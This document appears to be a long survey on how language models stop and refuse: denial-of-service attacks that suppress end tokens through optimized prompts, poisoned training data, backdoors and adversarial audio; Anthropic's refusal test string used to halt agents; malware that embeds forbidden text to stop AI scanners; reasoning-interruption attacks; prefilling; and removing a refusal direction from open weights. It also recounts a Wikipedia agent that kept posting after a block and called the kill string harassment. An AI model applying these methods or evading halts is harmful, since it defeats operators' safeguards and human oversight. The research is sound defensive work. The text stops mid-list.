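A token can be a diffusion model's leading candidate at some position for several steps and still not appear in the final text. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, measured how often this happens to refusal words, such as "sorry", in models without A2D. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word had been the leading candidate near the start of the answer, but one appeared in the final text in only 4.1%. In safe answers, the figures were 100% and 98%. Refusal words also remained the leading candidate for longer in safe answers, for an average of 21 consecutive steps compared with 7 in unsafe ones. Dream showed the same pattern.

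Early generation steps had the most influence. When the researchers put an agreeable phrase at the start of LLaDA's answer before generation began, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.3% to 93.9%. When they put the same phrase three-quarters of the way through the answer, the rate still rose to 29.7%. The phrase was in place from the first step in both cases, so its early presence mattered even when it appeared late in the text.

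Wang and colleagues then changed the server's filling rule without retraining the model. If a refusal word stays probable enough for three steps in a row near the start of the answer, and more probable than words of agreement, the server fills it in immediately. DIJA's success rate on HarmBench prompts fell from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.75% for Dream, with almost no loss in performance on mathematics and news classification. These reductions are much smaller than A2D's, but Wang and colleagues didn't test the two methods side by side. Their starting rate for DIJA on LLaDA is only about half the 82.9% that Jeung and colleagues measured on prompts from the same collection, so the absolute rates in the two papers are not comparable.

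## Inputs that keep a model from stopping

Any token that a model emits to stop itself, including the ordinary end-of-sequence token, can fail if something makes it less likely. An attacker who lowers its probability can keep a model writing until it reaches the server's length limit. The extra text may be harmless gibberish, but generating it uses up computing time. *ThinkTrap* (2025) notes that the computation needed to generate an answer grows in proportion to its length. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, one that makes a service slow, expensive or unavailable.

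A competitor or a malicious user might use these inputs to overload a provider. According to *Chatter Attack* (2026), ordinary users can be victims too. A document or code repository that they ask the model to read may contain the attack, or a dishonest intermediary may add it to their requests. Users who pay by the token then pay for the extra text.

### From optimized inputs to poisoned training data

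In February 2024, Geiping, Shu and colleagues, in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, used the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat to search for an input that would greatly lengthen its answers. The model's normal answers averaged 128 tokens, and the longest of 50 had 178. With the optimized input, the average rose to 6,019 tokens, or 14,613 under greedy decoding. If the stopping probability were the same at every step, lowering the end token's score by only about 3.9 would raise the average from 128 to 6,019 tokens.

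The researchers searched for inputs that would make the model start a long, repetitive text, rather than targeting the end token directly. Once the model had left the format of a chat answer, it kept producing gibberish. Gibberish seldom resembles a finished answer, which probably kept the end token unlikely. The researchers also found short inputs that made the model emit the end token at once.

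Optimized inputs of this kind look like nonsense and are hard to speak to a voice assistant. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) therefore gave seven models 125 plain-language requests for very long outputs. The models refused or stopped early, and average output lengths stayed under 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that a model rarely writes more than the longest answers in its fine-tuning data, so they changed that data.

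In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on ten examples, nine ordinary and one with a very long, repetitive answer. This cost less than a dollar. On 100 test requests for repetition, both models then ran to their limit of 16,384 tokens, however many repetitions the request specified. Models fine-tuned on ten ordinary examples instead averaged 489 and 584 tokens. The poisoned models' answers to ordinary questions were about as long and as good as before, so a routine check would probably miss the change.

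Someone who publishes a model controls all of its training and can make it fail to stop only when a trigger phrase appears. In this setting, Gao and colleagues removed the end token from the 1% of training examples that contained the trigger. This had almost no effect on three Llama models. Llama-2-7B-chat averaged 135 tokens when the trigger appeared, whether or not it was trained on the poisoned examples. Mistral 7B was more vulnerable, and its average rose from 125 to 2,843 tokens on one set of questions.

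When the researchers also penalized the end token during training, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral reached the 16,384-token limit, and the other two models averaged more than 13,000 tokens. Leaving the end token out of the poisoned examples probably had less effect on its own because the other 99% of the examples still taught the models to end ordinary answers. Adding the penalty actively trained the models not to stop.

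The same kind of poisoning also worked on agents that wrote code, ran operating-system commands or shopped online. When the trigger appeared, they got stuck in 90% to 100% of tests. A coding agent can get stuck by writing a short program that never finishes. The model's own output still ends normally, so a token limit doesn't help.

### Attacks that only send prompts

An attacker usually has to see a model's token probabilities to lower the end token's probability directly, and *ThinkTrap* says popular commercial interfaces don't normally reveal them. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, a benchmark from December 2025, Manu, Guo and colleagues tested attackers who knew how the model's tokenizer worked but could only send prompts and read the answers.

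The benchmark's main measure is the over-generation factor (OGF):

OGF = L / C

L is the number of tokens the model generates, and C is the size of its context window. An OGF of 1 means the model has written a full context window of new text. The stall rate is the share of attempts in which the model reaches the length limit without emitting the end token.

One attacker was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning to write text that made Llama-2-7B's answers longer. The researchers then used it 1,000 times against each of four models, limiting each answer to 16,384 tokens. That limit is four times the context window of three of the models, so their OGF could not exceed 4.

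| Model | OGF, no attack | OGF, attack | Stall rate, no attack | Stall rate, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 | 2.04 | 0.2% | 28.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 | 2.70 | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.8% | 0.3% |

Pythia's answers became longer on average while its stall rate fell, so counting only stalls would have missed the attack. Llama-2-13B-chat never stalled, but its average answer still grew from 369 to 2,055 tokens. Its chat training, which Llama-2-7B and Pythia lacked, does not by itself explain the absence of stalls, because Phi-3-mini is also trained to follow instructions and was the worst affected.

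The other attacker, an evolutionary search, looked for sequences of three to seven English words. Against Phi-3-mini, these produced an average OGF of 1.39, compared with 0.51 for random words and 0.96 for a prompt that openly asked the model never to stop. On Llama-2-7B the search averaged 0.47 against 0.42 for random words, but on DeepSeek-Coder it averaged 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 for random words. The DeepSeek-Coder result contradicts Manu and colleagues' own statement that the search outperformed every baseline on all three models they tried.

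The results are good evidence that an attacker can keep a small open model writing without access to its weights. They say less about commercial services, because the researchers tested no model with 30 billion parameters or more, tested no context window of 32,000 tokens or more, and left out providers' safeguards, such as rate limits. Many servers would also end the output once the context window was full, which would cap the OGF at 1.

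### Speech models that continue in silence

Attackers can also use speech, because small changes to a recording can affect a model without being audible to people. In *Never Stop Speaking* (August 2026), Cheng, Xiang and colleagues added such noise to recorded speech and played it to models that take in and produce sound directly. They used 100 clips from each of two public datasets and counted an attack as successful if the output reached a limit of 1,024 tokens.

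The attack succeeded in 87% of cases against LFM2.5-Audio (1.5 billion parameters) and in 84% against Fun-Audio-Chat (8 billion). Average output rose from 198 to 942 tokens for LFM2.5-Audio and from 214 to 920 for Fun-Audio-Chat. Random noise never succeeded. The words of the answers stayed largely the same, but long silences separated or followed them. An answer would therefore look normal to a program that checked only the transcript.

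Noise designed only to lower the end token's score succeeded in 79% of cases on LFM2.5-Audio and 77% on Fun-Audio-Chat. Cheng and colleagues consider this insufficient, for three reasons:

- **Timing:** The end token becomes more likely as an answer goes on. An attack that treats every step alike wastes effort on early steps, where the model was unlikely to stop anyway.
- **Competing tokens:** Lowering the end token's score has less effect if the scores of the leading candidates fall with it.
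- **Stability:** Pushing the end token's score down too hard can disturb the rest of the output and make generation fail early.

The full attack therefore also strengthened the leading candidates, aimed for a long expected output and kept the recording's meaning intact. These additions helped, but targeting the end token mattered most. When the researchers removed that part, the success rate on one model fell from 84% to 12%. Removing any other single part left it between 79% and 83%. With so few clips, a gain of seven or eight points over the simple attack could be chance. However, the full attack did better on all three models tested, under both sampling and greedy decoding, so the gain is probably real.

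The attack requires access to the model's weights, and noise designed for one model worked on another in only 7% to 13% of cases. MP3 compression also weakened the attack, though an attacker could design the noise to account for compression. Because outputs were capped at 1,024 tokens, the study can't show how much longer the models would have continued.

### Length limits and budgets

None of these attacks can get past a length limit that the server enforces, because the server counts tokens regardless of the end token's score. Geiping and colleagues remarked that a stricter limit would have been the better implementation. The limit also determines how much an attacker can gain from one request. In the speech study, the limit was about five times the normal length for LFM2.5-Audio, while the poisoned GPT-4o wrote more than thirty times as much as the version fine-tuned on ordinary examples.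 Gao and colleagues warned that providers increase this exposure whenever they raise their limits to allow longer answers.

A low token limit inconveniences users who need long answers. If a report takes 6,000 tokens and the limit is 4,000, the user has to ask for the rest, and the server has to process the first part again.

Discouraging repetition may not avoid this trade-off, even though many runaway outputs repeat themselves. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) tested two standard settings for this on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text as input. One lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and the other forbids repeated sequences. Attacked outputs still reached the maximum length with either setting. These settings can also damage legitimate long answers, such as tables and computer code, that need to repeat the same sequences.

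A limit on each request doesn't stop an attacker from sending many requests. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) therefore recommends a rolling budget of computing time for each user or access key, with delays for anyone who exceeds it. If the budget were counted in tokens, 100,000 an hour would allow only six outputs of 16,384 tokens. It would also delay a legitimate user who needed seven reports of that length within the hour. If the attack came from a poisoned document, the budget would protect other users, but the attack would use up the victim's own allowance.

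Token budgets also fail when a coding agent runs a program that never finishes. For such cases, *Unvalidated Trust* recommends hard limits on running time, memory and the number of reasoning and tool steps, and new authorization when the predicted cost is high. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) combines token limits with caps on processor time, memory and network use. A legitimate task that runs for hours would need an exception to these limits.

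### Making the end token more likely

Instead of cutting an answer off at a fixed length, a server can push the model toward ending it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, presented a defense from May 2025 that does this for users whose requests look suspicious:

1. The server compares each request's running time, use of the graphics processor, and input and output lengths with the averages for ordinary requests.
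2. If the request looks like an attack, the server lowers the user's reputation score, and users with low scores wait longer for their next turn.
3. The score also sets a bound on the length of the user's answers.
4. When an answer passes the bound, the server starts raising the end token's score.

Let S be the user's current reputation score and S₀ the score that new users receive. Let T be the server's maximum output length and M twice the average length of ordinary answers. The bound B is:

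B = M + (S / S₀) × (T − M)

If ordinary answers average 300 tokens and the maximum is 4,096, a user whose score has fallen to half the starting value has a bound of 600 + 0.5 × 3,496, or 2,348 tokens. A new user has a bound of 4,096, so the first attack from a new account can run to the full limit. An attacker who can keep opening accounts could repeat this full-length attack from each one.

Past the bound, the server replaces the end token's score s with:

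s′ = d × (η − 1/(n − B)) × (s + r)

Here n is the number of tokens so far, d is the average gap between the highest score and the end token's score, and η is a setting that controls how strong the push is. The term r grows each time the text repeats the token that has appeared most often since the bound, so repetition strengthens the push to end. As published, the formula can at first make the end token even less likely, because if s + r is negative, it is still multiplied by a large positive number. Continued repetition eventually makes the sum positive.

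The researchers tested the defense on six open models with ten ordinary users and a smaller number of attackers. Under one attack, the server completed up to about 500% more ordinary requests than when it handled requests in order of arrival. Much of the time saved came from pushing the models toward the end token. Without that push, two Llama models took between 1.3 and 3.6 times as long to process all the requests, depending on the model and the attack.

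The effect on ordinary users is less clear. With no attack under way, most models took about as long as before, but Llama 70B took 67% longer than when it handled requests in order of arrival. Average accuracy on samples of 100 questions from three standard tests rose for one model and fell by four points for each of two others. Zhang and colleagues attribute these changes to sampling. Those questions mostly need short answers, so they hardly test the effect of a length limit.

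The researchers describe legitimate requests for long text that their system might mistake for attacks, and report that none occurred in their experiments. The detection accuracy of about 99% was therefore measured without the users who have the most to lose. Someone who regularly asks for long reports might get a lower reputation score, then longer waits and answers that end too soon. An early end may also be harder to notice than a cut at a length limit, because the model's last sentence may be complete and a server that treats the stop token as usual will report a natural ending.

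The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies this kind of defense as containment. Containment keeps the service running when attacks get through, but it doesn't make the model less vulnerable to them.

### Lost availability and unsafe content

Zhang and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from resource attacks by their aims. Jailbreaks attack a model's compliance with its rules, while resource attacks threaten its speed and availability. Defenses against one don't work well against the other. Ten minutes of silence contains nothing for a dangerous-content filter to block, and dangerous instructions can easily fit within a 500-token limit.

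Attacks that make an answer endless can be technically very similar to attacks that keep a harmful answer going. Someone trying to suppress a reset token, which makes a model discard a harmful beginning, also has to keep one special token less likely than its competitors. In both cases, the operator can't rely on the model to stop, because the attacker's input affects the probability of stopping. The server can cut off an endless answer by counting tokens and seconds, whatever the text contains, but stopping a harmful answer requires something that judges the text.

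## Strings in the input that force a model to stop

An input can also make a model stop too soon. Geiping and colleagues needed Llama-2's weights to find inputs that ended its answers immediately. Anthropic's Claude models were once much easier to stop, because the company had published a string that stopped them.

### Anthropic's test string

Since Claude 4, Anthropic has run streaming classifiers, which monitor an answer as Claude writes it and can cut it off. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the developer's program then receives the text so far and the stop reason "refusal", but no message for the user. The program has to recognize the refusal and explain it to the user.

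Developers need to test that code, so the documentation included a string that reliably produced a refusal. A prompt that breaks Anthropic's rules makes a poor test because the classifiers may not react to it the same way every time. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), written by an AI agent that the string had halted, compares the string to EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag so that people can check their scanners.

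The string ended in 64 random-looking letters and digits, so unlike "###", it would practically never appear by accident. But anyone could plant it, and it could halt Claude if it appeared in the user's question, a document Claude looked up or the result of a tool call. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists form fields, support tickets, wiki pages, logs and shared chats as places where it could be hidden.

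The string was an in-band signal, like a typed "stop", but the classifiers ended the answer, so stopping didn't depend on the model following an instruction. Strangers could therefore use the string to halt an agent more reliably than Summer Yue could halt her own by typing orders.

The halt also recurred, because the model keeps no memory between requests and a chat program resends the earlier conversation, including the string, with each new one. Anthropic warned that refusals would continue until the program removed or changed the refused turn. In a shared chat, one participant could stop Claude from responding to anyone until someone edited the history.

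Frichette points out other uses. A customer of a shared service could put the string in their own sessions to disable a Claude-based program that checks those sessions for rule violations. An attacker could also use it to find out whether a product runs on Claude, since other models would not be expected to react to it. Anthropic documented a second string, for testing how programs handle hidden reasoning, but it didn't work reliably in Frichette's limited tests.

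### The string on a blog and on Wikipedia

Some people have used the string to keep Claude away. The blogger Aphyr added it to every page of his site because he was getting so much spam written by language models. When he asked Claude about a page that contained it, the chat paused with a notice about safety filters.

In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only where the page formatted it as code. This may be because software converts web pages to simpler text before Claude reads them and changes some punctuation outside code, which would break an exact match. Claude often read a stored copy of a page, so he expected the change to take a few days to have full effect.

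The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes a Claude-based agent that wrote new Wikipedia articles in violation of the site's rules. In March 2026, an editor posted the string, the agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account. Gizmodo also reported that an editor had used a "Claude killswitch".

About a week later, the agent returned to answer a question on its talk page, which blocked accounts can usually still edit. An editor tried the string again, but this time the agent kept writing. It filed a complaint on the page, calling the string harassment. The editor it had accused searched the agent's public code history and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

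The agent's account describes such a change. Every scheduled run that fetched the talk page stopped without an error message. The logs showed only violations of Anthropic's usage policy, so the operator first removed the agent's Wikipedia task. That didn't help, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then had the software replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the context that still contained it. An AI agent's account of its own history is weak evidence, but the editor's discovery supports this one.

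The string stopped working once the operator knew about it. Wikipedia eventually stopped the agent from posting there by revoking its right to edit even its talk page, a restriction that the site's servers enforce.

A 2026 version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation, with examples for Claude Opus 4.7, no longer contains the string. According to Frichette, Anthropic had also patched its systems by May 2026, and the string no longer triggered a refusal. The patch ended the attack but also removed developers' documented way to trigger a refusal on demand.

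### When a halted review looks complete

The consequences are worse when the halted program was supposed to check something. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, describes an automated reviewer that stops before it runs any checks. Suppose a company uses Claude to review its suppliers' security documents, and one supplier hides the string in a footer:

1. The program puts the document in a prompt and asks Claude which checks to run.
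2. The string triggers a refusal, so Claude calls no tools and reports no problems.
3. The refusal arrives as a successful response. The program looks only for error codes and finds none.
4. The program counts the reported problems, gets zero and records the review as complete.

The supplier passes because nothing reviewed the document.

This mistake is easier to make with batches. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refused request in a batch counts as "succeeded", so if the company submits 1,000 documents in one batch and Claude refuses 20, all 1,000 can appear as successes. In Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", just as a finished answer does. A second field can identify the refusal, but it may be empty.

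A program should therefore accept a review only if it contains a result for every required check. Olejnik recommends marking a halted review as incomplete and sending the document through another route, such as a filter that doesn't use a language model. He also recommends handling documents separately, so that one refusal can't stop the rest of a batch.

Treating every refusal as a failed review also has drawbacks. If the company holds all refused documents for a person to read, anyone who can insert text into someone else's document can delay its owner's work. If the company lets refused documents through, anyone can avoid the review. A conventional filter reduces both problems, although it may miss things a language model would have caught.

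### Filtering the input and clearing the history

Operators can also filter out a known string before the text reaches the model. The filter has to cover web pages and tool results as well as users' messages. According to the halted agent's account, it submitted such a filter to the project behind its software, to run by default on everything the agent fetches and on its search results. This kind of filter also alters legitimate text, such as a security article that prints the string as an example.

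If the string is already in the history, the program has to delete or rewrite the message that contains it. Clearing the whole conversation is simpler, but the agent may lose track of its task. Without a filter, the string comes back the next time the agent reads the page it came from.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* recommends sending a refused request to another Claude model. That can help when one model's classifiers block a harmless request and another's don't. Switching models probably wouldn't have helped against the test string, which Frichette describes as affecting Claude models generally.

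### Malware written to trigger a refusal

There is little evidence that malware has used the test string itself. Frichette's page cites one case of "vibe reversing" malware but doesn't describe it. There is better evidence of malware that tries to trigger a refusal with forbidden subject matter.

Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, analyzed a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through JavaScript packages. Many development teams have a language model check packages before they install them. The malicious file opened with text about classified weapons documents, addressed to any model that read it. The text was meant to trigger a safety filter so that the model would never deliver a verdict. Attackers more often add text claiming that a file is safe.

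Cohen tried the same file on several models through chatbots, APIs, a coding agent and a local installation. Anthropic's filter blocked Claude's analysis in every setup. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a filter blocked the response when Cohen used the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and reported the malicious code and the planted text.

In the blocked cases, the models had begun to point out the suspicious code before the filter replaced their analysis with a refusal, so they could recognize the malware. Cohen tested one file with the filter settings in use at the time and expects the results to change as companies adjust them.

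Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, relays a similar report about spyware. The file begins with fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons, inside a comment that the computer skips when it runs the program. The two reports are so similar that they may describe the same campaign, so they may not be independent evidence. They show that attackers have tried the method, but neither describes a victim whose scanner missed malware because of it.

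Removing a known string doesn't prevent this attack, because an attacker can keep rewording the forbidden text. But conventional detection still works. Cohen's team could recognize the package without any model because it ran a program on installation, even though it was presented as containing only type definitions. Cohen also recommends treating text written to manipulate a scanner as a warning sign, since harmless packages rarely contain any.

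### Reasoning models that return no answer

Other inputs interfere with the end-of-thinking token, which separates a reasoning model's working from its answer. In *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack*, Cui, Cai and Wang (2025) studied inputs that made DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, return an empty answer. An earlier version of the attack used complicated word problems and sometimes needed more than 5,000 tokens.

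The researchers found that simple arithmetic could also produce empty answers. They prepared 25 inputs for each of the four basic operations and 25 based on word problems, and tried each input three times. After another language model shortened the inputs, those based on subtraction produced an empty answer in 49 of 75 attempts (65.33%). Shortening raised the success rate for subtraction but lowered it for multiplication and division, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

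*Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (Cui and Zuo, 2025) reports that R1 was omitting the end-of-thinking token, not emitting it too early as previously suspected. R1 wrote out its working and then ended its output without giving an answer. When Cui and Zuo added the token after the working, R1 answered normally. A server could therefore in principle detect an empty answer, insert the token as in budget forcing, and let the model continue. In the earlier tests, starting R1's output with a single space also largely prevented empty answers.

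Cui and Zuo then designed an attack that did make the token appear early. It needed only 109 tokens of added text, while the shortened arithmetic inputs averaged more than 2,000. R1 usually ended its reasoning section within 50 tokens, then kept reasoning in the answer. Wu and colleagues saw similar reasoning leakage, but here the leaked reasoning could fill the entire answer.

The researchers tested 50 questions from each of three sets, which covered general reasoning, grade-school mathematics and algebra. Under the conditions most favorable to the attack, the output lacked the correct answer in 96.33% of cases on average. That figure would include any questions R1 would have answered wrongly without an attack.

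A low length limit made this attack more effective because the leaked reasoning had less space to fill. An operator who lowers the limit to cut off endless outputs could therefore make it easier. Even with a limit of 5,000 tokens, the leaked reasoning sometimes took up the whole answer.

The attack needed a different special token on DeepSeek's own service than on other companies' copies of R1, so an attacker had to know which version a product used. Cui and Zuo suggest checking the output for stray special tokens, which the server can do regardless of the model's behavior. They also suggest a system prompt telling the model to ignore such tokens, but that works only if the model follows the prompt.

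Neither paper reports a fix from DeepSeek. Both cover attacks on R1 only, so their results don't show whether later models have the same flaw. Something similar may also happen without an attacker. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Marjanović and colleagues in which long documents sometimes overloaded R1 and it stopped before it had finished reasoning.

### Training a trigger into a model

The test string worked because Anthropic's systems recognized it. A response to a trigger can also be trained into a model's weights. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained models to keep writing when certain phrases appeared in the input. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The same approach could teach a model to emit its end token when the input contains a secret phrase.

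In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study of how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. About 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on every model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

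Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. On that assumption, if 250 poisoned documents were enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed more than 5,000. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents would make up only about a millionth of the largest dataset. The number of poisoned examples, rather than their percentage, also mattered during fine-tuning.

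The main backdoor in the study made models write gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the study didn't measure how many documents it would take to make a model stop. The number may well be similar, since emitting a single end token is simple to learn, but that is a guess. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's data filters, and today's largest models are much bigger than 13 billion parameters.

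A developer could add a stop trigger far more easily, because the developer chooses the training data. In an open model, every downloaded copy would contain the trigger, though anyone running a copy could disable it once they knew about it.

### Public and secret stop strings

The creator of a stop string must decide who should know it. If the string is public, developers can test their programs with it, anyone can verify that it works, and website owners and Wikipedia editors can use it without permission. But attackers can also plant it, and operators who want to keep an agent running can filter it out. A public string therefore mainly stops programs whose operators are careless or don't object to their being stopped.

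A secret string avoids these problems only as long as it stays secret, which is hard because using it reveals it. If an editor posted the string on a talk page, the agent's operator could find it by comparing what the agent read before each halt. Outsiders couldn't check whether the string worked or whether it halted programs it shouldn't, so they would have to trust its owner. If they discovered the string in a model's weights, they might not be able to tell it from an attacker's backdoor.

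A leaked trigger is also harder to disable in an open model. Anthropic could disable its test string for everyone because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic or its partners control. The developer of an open model can't remove a trigger from copies that people have already downloaded.

Testing doesn't require a magic string in the text. A reader of Aphyr's blog suggested that Anthropic might accept the trigger only in the body of the request and not in the input. For example, the developer's program could turn on a separate test setting that makes the server return a simulated refusal, and no web page or document could cause one. This would meet the original need for testing, but it wouldn't let a Wikipedia editor stop someone else's agent.

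A digital signature could replace the secret string for stops ordered by an authorized outsider. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a private key can create one, so the method could be public without letting everyone issue stop orders. Each order would have to name a particular conversation and an expiry time, or an attacker could copy it into another conversation. The software that checks the signature would also have to run somewhere the agent's operator can't change it.

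## How learned refusal differs from a stop token

A server can act on a stop token or a stop string because each is a fixed symbol. Learned refusal consists of ordinary words, such as "I can't help with that", so the server has no fixed symbol to act on.

### How developers train a model to refuse

Developers usually train refusal in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good answers, and for a harmful request the good answer is a refusal. If x is the request and y the refusal, training minimizes:

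L = −Σ log π(y(t) | x, y before t), summed over the positions t of y

No position is special in this sum, so the model learns a refusal as it learns any other text. In the second stage, it learns from preferences between answers. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers and gets a higher reward for refusing than for giving harmful help. Another method, DPO, has also been used to train reset tokens.

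Neither stage creates a single signal that means "refused". Training makes a whole family of texts more likely. If R is the set of answers that count as refusals, the chance that the model refuses is:

P(refusal | x) = Σ π(y | x), summed over all y in R

A server can read the probability of a stop token directly from the model's output at each step. It can't read the probability of refusal this way, because there are too many possible refusals to add up their probabilities, and no exact boundary separates them from other answers. The practical way to estimate it is to generate answers and judge whether each one is a refusal.

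### Recognizing a refusal

Many refusals start with the same few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma 7B model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

A program can search for such phrases. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This method finds memorized refusals, but it also counts answers that say "I'm sorry" for another reason, and answers that apologize and then give the dangerous instructions. The researchers therefore added a separate safety score, using the classifier Llama Guard 2 to label each answer safe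 or unsafe.

Some answers are hard to classify even for a careful reader. A model may decline to write a fraudulent email but list what makes one convincing. It may begin with a disclaimer and then answer, as one of Jain and colleagues' models did when asked for its opinion on climate change. Kim, Park and Choi (2025) found in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models* that a model may also refuse only after completing a harmful sentence.

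Judges that classify answers as refusals make mistakes, which matter most when refusals are rare. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 1,000 requests and the judge misclassifies 9% of refusals and 9% of other answers. The judge will label about 131 answers as refusals, and about 86 of those labels will be wrong. Counting stop tokens avoids this error, although the count doesn't show whether the model emitted them in the right places.

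### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training acts mostly on the opening of an answer. They took harmful answers to the 330 instructions and measured, at each position, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token predictions of chat models and their base models. The divergence was far larger over the first few tokens than later. A few words into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted much the same continuation as a model without safety training.

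In another test, the researchers gave base models the opening words of a refusal. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the rest of the answer harmful.

| Base model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 1.0% |

These models had no safety training, but they learned from ordinary text how sentences that start this way usually continue. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first words of its responses.

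Both stages of training allow this shortcut. People who write example answers don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so the reward rarely depends on what follows one. If 999 of 1,000 practice answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, only one can teach the model to recover from a harmful opening.

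The shortcut helps explain why prefilling works. Attack success rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more tokens of a harmful answer. The shortcut may also explain why fine-tuning removes refusal so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning changed the predictions for the first few tokens the most.

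The same researchers then trained models on answers that begin harmfully and turn into a refusal, which often made the models more robust. This teaches the same behavior as a reset token, but the correction is ordinary text, so no special token marks the harmful beginning for the server to delete.

Later work has tried to extend the effect of training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers, up to position 128. Its staged training produced about three times as much total suppression as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better. The shallowness that Qi and colleagues found therefore results from how developers trained those models and is not a fixed property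 of refusal.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looked for signs inside the model that it recognizes harmful answers. The researchers reinserted the special tokens that mark the start of the model's turn partway through answers and examined the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless answers were much easier to tell apart at the inserted tokens than at the last token the model had written, and the difference grew as the answer got longer. So a model's internal state can clearly indicate that its answer is harmful even when the model doesn't refuse. A provider could act on that sign, but its server would have to insert the tokens and read the internal state rather than rely on the model to decline.

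### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for what refusal depends on inside the model. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern in those numbers that can be present more or less strongly. To find a candidate for refusal, the researchers subtracted one average from another:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

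They used 128 requests of each kind and repeated the calculation at every layer and at several positions after the request. They then tested the candidates on 32 further requests of each kind and kept the one that was best at turning refusal on and off while changing little else.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examines 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction from the models' activations mostly stopped them from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

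Together, the two tests are good evidence that the direction causes refusal rather than just accompanying it. They also show how vulnerable an open model is, since someone with the weights can remove the direction permanently without any harmful training examples. On 159 HarmBench prompts, this attack succeeded in 78% to 84% of cases on three Qwen models. On Llama-2 7B, it succeeded in 22.6% of cases with the default system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and 79.9% without it. The higher figure is the relevant one for a downloaded copy, because whoever runs it can leave out the system prompt.

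The claim that a single direction controls refusal has held up less well. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, summarizes two challenges from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

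*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, and those for safety and content rules were more like one another than like those for missing abilities or vague requests. Yet strengthening any of them led to much the same trade-off between proper and needless refusals. The paper attributes this to a core set of internal features that all the kinds share, while other features shape the style of each refusal. Much of the 2024 finding therefore still holds, because although refusal has more than one component, an attacker who alters the shared features can still affect most of it.

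Newer models also have a usable refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted one from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by comparing requests the models had refused with requests they hadn't. The paper also found that forcing a model to answer with a single letter suppresses refusal. One possible reason is that a one-letter answer leaves no room for the words of a refusal.

### Is a stop token the stronger safeguard?

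If an attacker can skip or remove refusal this easily, a dedicated stop token may look like the better safeguard. The argument for it rests on four premises:

1. The server enforces the token.
2. A program can detect it without a judge.
3. The model emits it when it should.
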